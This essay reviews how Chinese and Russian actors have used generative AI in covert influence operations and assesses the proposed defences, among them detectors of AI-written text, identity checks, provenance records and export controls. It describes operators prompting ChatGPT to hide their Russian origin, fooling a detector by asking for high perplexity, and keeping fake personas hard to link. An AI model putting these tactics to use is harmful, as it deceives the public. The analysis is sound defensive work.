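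Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, the Vanderbilt University researchers who revealed the documents, called this kind of propaganda "operational", but the evidence for that is thin. The documents do not make clear whether GoPro ever wrote and distributed posts automatically or whether the campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan worked, and US officials saw no sign of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States. An earlier effort to build support for China's Covid policies with fake Facebook accounts seems to have made little difference. GoLaxy denies building a bot network and calls the reporting misinformation. Even if the documents are genuine, many of the boasts in them are a company's claims about its own product.

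Ohlberg (2026) is more cautious in *Outsourcing Influence*, a study of the Chinese firms that monitor and manipulate public opinion. The fake accounts in the files were at an early stage, fully autonomous systems were mostly still in testing, and people still ran most such operations with the help of software. GoLaxy had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money.

Ohlberg also describes how GoLaxy tries to avoid detection. Each persona posts from a single device with a stable internet address and keeps to one time zone. These measures make the accounts harder to link but also make each extra account more expensive. The 2023 paper overlooked this kind of expense.

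### The Chinese operators who used ChatGPT

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company banned. OpenAI named one group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They wrote prompts in Chinese asking for comments and comic strips in English that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They also posed as immigrants, students and mothers living in the United States, and asked for code to automate logins across several platforms.

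The operators' work reports recommended giving Facebook personas a believable daily life and keeping backup accounts in case of removal. This is close to what Marcellino and colleagues had predicted, except that the operators planned to combine the personas with paid Facebook advertisements. The 2023 paper had suggested that use of such advertisements might shrink.

The operators of the other group, "Tech and Tariffs", used vocabulary that resembled that of China's police and public security bodies, though OpenAI could not establish who employed them. They used ChatGPT to make cartoons of President Trump and batches of short comments on American tariffs, and asked for some material in Italian, Japanese and the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data, but OpenAI's models did not appear to have written those posts.

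Most of the posts OpenAI found from both campaigns had little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also reported that the campaigns did not appear to have been effective. OpenAI depends on data centres and was itself a target, so it had an interest in publicising foreign involvement in this debate, which makes its admission of such small reach more credible.

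### The Russia-linked institute

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts in Russia that used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026) found that the institute's website listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being its partner. The institute "strongly rejects" the allegations, according to The Jerusalem Post.

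The operators asked ChatGPT for posts, mostly in English, and told it to remove any clues that the writer was Russian. The posts criticised Ukraine and Western governments and promoted the institute's "sovereignty index", on which Russia does well. The campaign often used AI-generated personas, profile photos and videos of people speaking to camera. It appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, where most posts had few views. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of level three on the Breakout Scale, meaning it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences.

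AI did help make the messenger more plausible here, as Marcellino and colleagues expected. But the operators were faking an authority, which may take only a website and a few dozen respectable names, not the crowd needed to fake a majority.

### Storm-1516

The largest measured effect comes from Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that relied much less on fake people. It invents a scandal, posts it online and uses influencers to introduce it to communities likely to believe it. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University studied eleven of its stories about President Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance and explained their results to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*.

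The stories contained words that people had not used about Zelenskyy before, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count how many posts on X mentioned him, and how many of those contained the new word, before and after each story appeared. On average, a story accounted for about 8 per cent of all conversation about him in the week after its release.

The invented shopping trip drew a lot of attention, but that doesn't show how many people believed it. Linvill argues that the campaign mainly aims to change what people talk about. The word counts also include people who mocked or debunked the story. The researchers chose stories that were already well documented, and these may have been more successful than the average Storm-1516 invention.

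The 8 per cent also does not measure the effect of AI. Linvill and Warren wrote in *Infektion's Evolution* (2023), an early report on the campaign, that it did not depend primarily on large investments in fake personas with social influence. The evidence on AI comes from another Clemson study, *Generative propaganda* (2025) by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, which examined a Russian-backed news site, DCWeekly.org, before and after its operators adopted generative AI. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, Wack and colleagues found in nearly 23,000 articles that the site had doubled its output without becoming less persuasive.

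### Which predictions have held

The prediction that content would become cheaper to produce has held up well. DCWeekly doubled its output, and the operators that OpenAI banned could write in languages they may not have spoken. Marcellino and colleagues were also right that many kinds of actor would adopt the technology. The known Chinese users include contractors and people who appear to work with the police. Investigators did not identify the PLA as the operator in any of these cases, although GoLaxy has listed military bodies among its clients.

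AI has replaced less labour than expected in the 2023 paper. In February 2026, OpenAI described a Chinese user, apparently linked to law enforcement, whose draft status report mentioned 300 human operators using AI in a single province.

No known campaign came close to targeting the whole United States with tailored content by 2024. The 2023 paper had described this as possible rather than certain, so it was not strictly wrong, but the date was much too early judging by what investigators have found. Former US officials told The New York Times that China meddled in some local races that year but largely stayed out of the presidential one. Shortly before the election, a US intelligence official said that AI was speeding up influence operations but had not revolutionised them. No one has yet proven that a large network of synthetic personas can convince real people of a majority that doesn't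 exist.

One pro-China campaign on YouTube, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute named "Shadow Play", did reach a large audience, with about 120 million views by December 2023. It used AI for thumbnails and probably for voice-overs. However, its videos were essays for a general audience, and it did not need thousands of accounts that passed for ordinary citizens.

### Why exposed operations are a biased sample

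Investigators can only count the operations they find, and the best-hidden ones may be quite different. OpenAI sees what people type into ChatGPT but not what they type into a Chinese model running on their own computers, and it reports that China's "cyber special operations" favour such models. The people it catches may therefore be the less careful ones. Investigators would also miss a network of perfectly convincing personas, because nobody would recognise it as a network.

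The bias can also run the other way, because a story that reaches millions of people is more likely to attract researchers than one that nobody reads. Storm-1516 and Shadow Play may be well known partly for that reason. A lack of evidence for a hidden network is also not evidence that one exists.

The GoLaxy files are especially useful because they were leaked, so the evidence doesn't depend on a platform having detected the accounts. They describe immature personas, trouble with Facebook and a shortage of money, which counts against the idea that Chinese firms were already running huge, undetectable networks. But the files cover only one company, and most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before the models such a company could use today.

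## The defences proposed and how they have fared

Marcellino and colleagues started from the premise that generative AI is everywhere and that nobody regulates it worldwide, so a defence cannot depend on every government and developer following the same rules. They described their proposals as "options for consideration" rather than firm recommendations, and noted that many involve trade-offs, such as free speech against security. They were more definite in places, writing that platforms should do more to remove fake accounts and stop malign actors from opening new ones. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino repeated this in their TIME commentary a month later.

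### Detecting AI-written text

Detectors of machine-written text on sale in early 2023 mostly measured perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable the words are. Marcellino and colleagues called these tools crude and trivial to defeat. Asking ChatGPT to use varied words "with a perplexity of about 600" was enough to fool OpenAI's own detector, which the company later withdrew.

Newer detectors are better but still struggle with short posts. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set each detector to flag 1 per cent of human-written documents, then tested it on shorter texts. Fast-DetectGPT caught 72 per cent of machine-written texts, but only 32 per cent when the texts were 50 words long. RADAR seemed to improve, from 24 to 74 per cent, but it also flagged 61 per cent of human-written 50-word texts. Binoculars was stable at every length, so a platform's choice of detector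 matters greatly.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 short posts are machine-written. At these rates, Fast-DetectGPT would catch 320 of them and wrongly flag 990 posts by real people. RADAR would catch 740 and wrongly flag about 60,000.

A platform can do better by looking at everything an account has written. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had two freely downloadable models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users. Each model received a description of a user, sometimes with examples of the user's past replies, and wrote a message for a conversation the user had joined. The researchers trained detectors on these messages, then tested the new detectors and several existing ones on both the imitations and real Twitter bots. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

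| What the detector sees | Imitations made for the study | Real Twitter bots |
|---|---|---|
| One post | 0.60–0.97 | 0.54–0.72 |
| All of an account's posts | 0.63–0.99 | 0.67–0.99 |

A detector can combine weak clues from several posts, and with 20 posts per account one of the new detectors scored about 0.97 on the real bots. A persona that posts about its dog for months before mentioning politics therefore gives a detector more evidence. But these bots were easy to detect, both because they date from before AI writing reached its current quality and because researchers had only found them through posts that exposed them as bots. Imitations by the larger model were harder to detect, as were those based on a user's past replies. Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against banning accounts automatically based on these scores.

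Even a perfect detector would only show that a machine wrote the text. Many real people now use AI to write or translate their posts, and paid trolls can still write theirs without it.

### Fake accounts and identity checks

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. About 200 of these had posted about American AI and energy policy, according to *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026). In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026), Renée DiResta, who used to study such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, calls this X's first public takedown in years.

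Zhang (2026) points out in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* that X did not say what the other accounts were doing. Twitter suspended a Chinese network of about the same size in 2019, so the number of accounts is not a sign of generative AI. In January 2026, X's then head of product, Nikita Bier, said that the Chinese government had a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts, registered before he restricted sign-up. If Bier was right and the bot farm came from that pool, X removed 2 to 4 per cent of it. Stricter registration makes new accounts more expensive, but it doesn't remove the old ones and probably makes them more valuable.

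As a stronger measure, Marcellino and colleagues suggested that the government could require platforms to verify who is behind each account, much as banks verify their customers. This would make automated manipulation harder to scale, since an operator would have to steal, forge or rent an identity for every persona.

The authors also gave the main objection, which is that anonymity protects unpopular speech, including criticism of the government, and people may keep quiet if they have to identify themselves first. They called the idea potentially powerful but complicated, and did not say which consideration should take priority. They added that Russia and China could still manipulate platforms under their influence, and gave WeChat, TikTok and VKontakte as examples.

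This treatment is fair but brief. A platform could check identities privately and let people post under pseudonyms. That would hide a critic's identity from an employer, but a court could still order the platform to reveal it, or a hacker could steal it. The checks would burden every user, and a well-funded state could still pay real people to lend their names. A universal requirement seems hard to justify when most of the networks investigators have exposed reached so few people.

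The United States has no general requirement of this kind, and voluntary verification can be weak. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because users could buy its "verified" blue tick without the company meaningfully checking who they were.

### Records of origin and labels

Platforms could also help people confirm what is genuine. Marcellino and colleagues suggested recording the history of pictures and documents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. Anyone could then check when and where a picture originated and whether someone had changed it. A similar system could record the reputations of journalists.

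The technology industry has mostly adopted a simpler version, the C2PA standard, in which a camera or program attaches a cryptographically signed record to a file. Google's Pixel 10 phones do this for photographs, and OpenAI does it for generated images. The record is easy to lose, because screenshots don't preserve it and many platforms strip it from uploads.

Labelling rules require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. China's rules took effect in September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act contains a similar requirement. An operator who runs a downloaded model to pass for an American has no reason to add a label, even if the law requires one.

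None of this does much about astroturfing. A photograph of a real dog can have a perfect record of its origin and still appear on a fake person's account, and a two-line opinion about tariffs has no useful origin to record. A missing record would also be suspicious only if most genuine posts had one.

### Exposing foreign campaigns

Marcellino and colleagues expected *public attribution* (saying openly who is behind a campaign) to become harder as campaigns became harder to detect. They wanted governments to agree on attribution standards in advance and regulation to give researchers access to platform data.

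Both depend on combining different kinds of evidence. A platform can see internet addresses, logins and devices, while outside researchers can follow a campaign from one platform to another. DiResta explains that these technical signals may show that a network operates from China without showing who runs it or whether the government directs it.

Outside researchers can also check whether a campaign mattered. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. Of 705,864 tweets, 592,333 had no likes.

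Access has since become harder and more expensive, and the European Commission's fine was also partly for X's failure to give researchers access to public data. The Clemson researchers who studied Storm-1516 told Jackson and Hendrix that they got around this with commercial monitoring tools, which can count the posts that contain a word even when they do not supply the posts. This works for an invented story about Cartier jewellery, but it would not work for thousands of personas expressing an ordinary opinion in different words, which was the main concern of the 2023 paper.

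The US government has withdrawn from much of this work. It has dismantled the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda. It has also cut thousands of workers whose jobs included keeping elections secure, according to CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security*. Clark and Mannix (2026) report in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* that President Trump's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency that helps protect elections, which could mean 900 more layoffs. DiMolfetta (2026) found in *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* that states and companies reported getting less federal help before the 2026 midterms.

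The administration's defenders see some of this work as censorship. Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, accused the Global Engagement Center of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election, through a research partnership that DiResta helped run. DiResta replies that the center sent the partnership 15 relevant tips, that the researchers thought nine were worth raising with a platform, and that none included a request to censor anyone. DiResta is defending her own work, but these are small numbers for a censorship campaign. Still, a tip from a government carries some pressure even without a request, and clear public rules for such contacts would have been better than closing the center.

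Private researchers can do some of the work the government used to do. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516. But more than 850,000 people saw it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

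### Hardware limits, training and diplomacy

In 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI hardware to China and Russia. Marcellino and colleagues thought such limits might help, because chips are easier to control than software and training a leading model takes many of them. They acknowledged that bans are hard to enforce and that the United States cannot stop some potential users, such as Iran.

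A more basic problem is that a manipulator only needs to run a model that someone else has already trained. Trokhymovych and colleagues used two models. Google's Gemma 3n is small enough to run on a laptop. Qwen3, a much larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced imitations that were harder to detect. Export controls may delay future Chinese models, but they are too late to prevent convincing fake posts.

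The authors proposed that the US armed forces improve their training with case studies and simulated online environments, and run exercises in which staff work out how an adversary might use generative AI. They also suggested teaching troops to recognise generated images by errors such as extra fingers. This advice is less useful now because newer image models rarely make that mistake.

Their diplomatic proposals began with unofficial talks between Chinese and American researchers to find out whether the two governments might agree to restrain their own use and limit misuse by private groups. The most ambitious option was arms control. China and Russia have publicly favoured it for what they call "information weapons", but the authors noted that attempts at cyber arms control had failed. Verification would be very difficult because the same language model can write both advertisements and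 propaganda, and a government can leave the propaganda to a contractor.

Cooperation with Taiwan requires less trust in an adversary. Marcellino and his co-authors wanted Washington to share evidence with Taipei and to watch for Chinese models trained on PTT, a Taiwanese forum similar to Reddit, as an early sign of Beijing's intentions.

### Whether safeguards in Western models matter

Marcellino and colleagues argued that restrictions on ChatGPT would not affect how Russia used YaLM 100B, an openly available Russian model, or how the PLA used the Chinese model PanGu-Alpha. They were right about those models, but Western safeguards may still affect foreign states, because their operators often use Western models.

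In May 2024, OpenAI reported that Iranian, Chinese and Russian actors had used its tools for covert campaigns, none of them particularly successful, according to Biddle's Intercept article *Pentagon Document* (2025). OpenAI disrupted another Iranian campaign that August, according to RAND's *Social Media Manipulation in the Era of AI* (2024). In 2026, OpenAI banned the Chinese and Russian operators described earlier.

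These bans removed the operators' accounts and, more usefully, exposed their prompts and work reports, which nobody could have found by reading social media. However, a banned operator can switch to a downloaded model that OpenAI cannot monitor, so the safeguards are useful for gathering intelligence but do little to stop a determined state.

The 2023 paper also covered only the models that propagandists use. The morning after the Talarico video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated its false claim to people who asked about it. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations article that chatbots are prone to repeating false claims when a story is new and nobody has yet published a rebuttal. She thinks AI companies should make chatbots warn users when information is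 limited or thinly sourced. Such a safeguard would hinder a Russian campaign even if the Russians used no Western models, because it would apply to the chatbots their audience uses.

### American use of the same technology

Marcellino and colleagues urged the US government, at a minimum, to declare publicly the principles that would govern its own use of generative AI. Their model was the State Department's February 2023 declaration on responsible military use of AI. They hoped that other countries might follow, though they doubted that China or Russia would find such a statement reassuring.

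Two years later, Marcellino was the first author of a report advising the Pentagon to acquire generative AI for influence activities. He wrote it with Jonathan Welch, Brittany Clayton, Stephen Webber and Thomas Goode. They interviewed 18 experts and held a workshop with 24 people from the Pentagon's influence organisations, according to *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI* (2025). RAND's summary, *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities*, defines influence activities to include both open messages and deception, so the report's advice is not in itself a proposal for American astroturfing.

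The authors argue that the United States needs generative AI to compete with China and Russia, and that it would let fewer people produce more material. Some of the uses they list are fairly harmless, such as translating equipment manuals for a partner's army. Others include testing messages on a chatbot that stands in for the target audience and cloning an enemy commander's voice to persuade troops to surrender. Cloning a commander's voice might save lives, but the fake Zelenskyy video of 2022 was also made to persuade troops to surrender.

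In passages quoted in The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025), the report acknowledges that greater scale could magnify the damage from a bad decision. An operation might influence the wrong audience, harm civilians or undermine American credibility. The report adds that it is increasingly difficult to avoid affecting people in the United States.

The military's interest goes beyond translation. Biddle obtained a US Special Operations Command document listing technology it hoped to buy within five to seven years. The list included a system of AI agents with specialised roles to "increase the scale of influence operations", and the document also mentioned suppressing dissenting arguments. The system resembles the one Li Bicheng proposed, and the document, like his articles, does not show that anyone has built or used such a system. A spokesperson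 told Biddle that humans would oversee any such tools and that the command's operations do not target the American public. US law and Pentagon policy generally prohibit military propaganda aimed at Americans, but posts written for foreigners can easily reach them.

There is also little evidence that covert American personas would work. Earlier pro-Western campaigns achieved little, and the tactic has mostly failed for America's adversaries too. Using it would risk the United States' credibility.

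The 2025 summary reports that no Pentagon-wide plan addressed what generative AI means for influence activities, and it recommends guidelines for AI-generated material. Internal guidelines would not replace the public declaration proposed in 2023. The United States could follow both recommendations by promising not to create fake citizens and using AI for translation, analysis and messages under its own name. If it buys the system that Special Operations Command described, China and Russia would have good reason to dismiss any declaration as propaganda.
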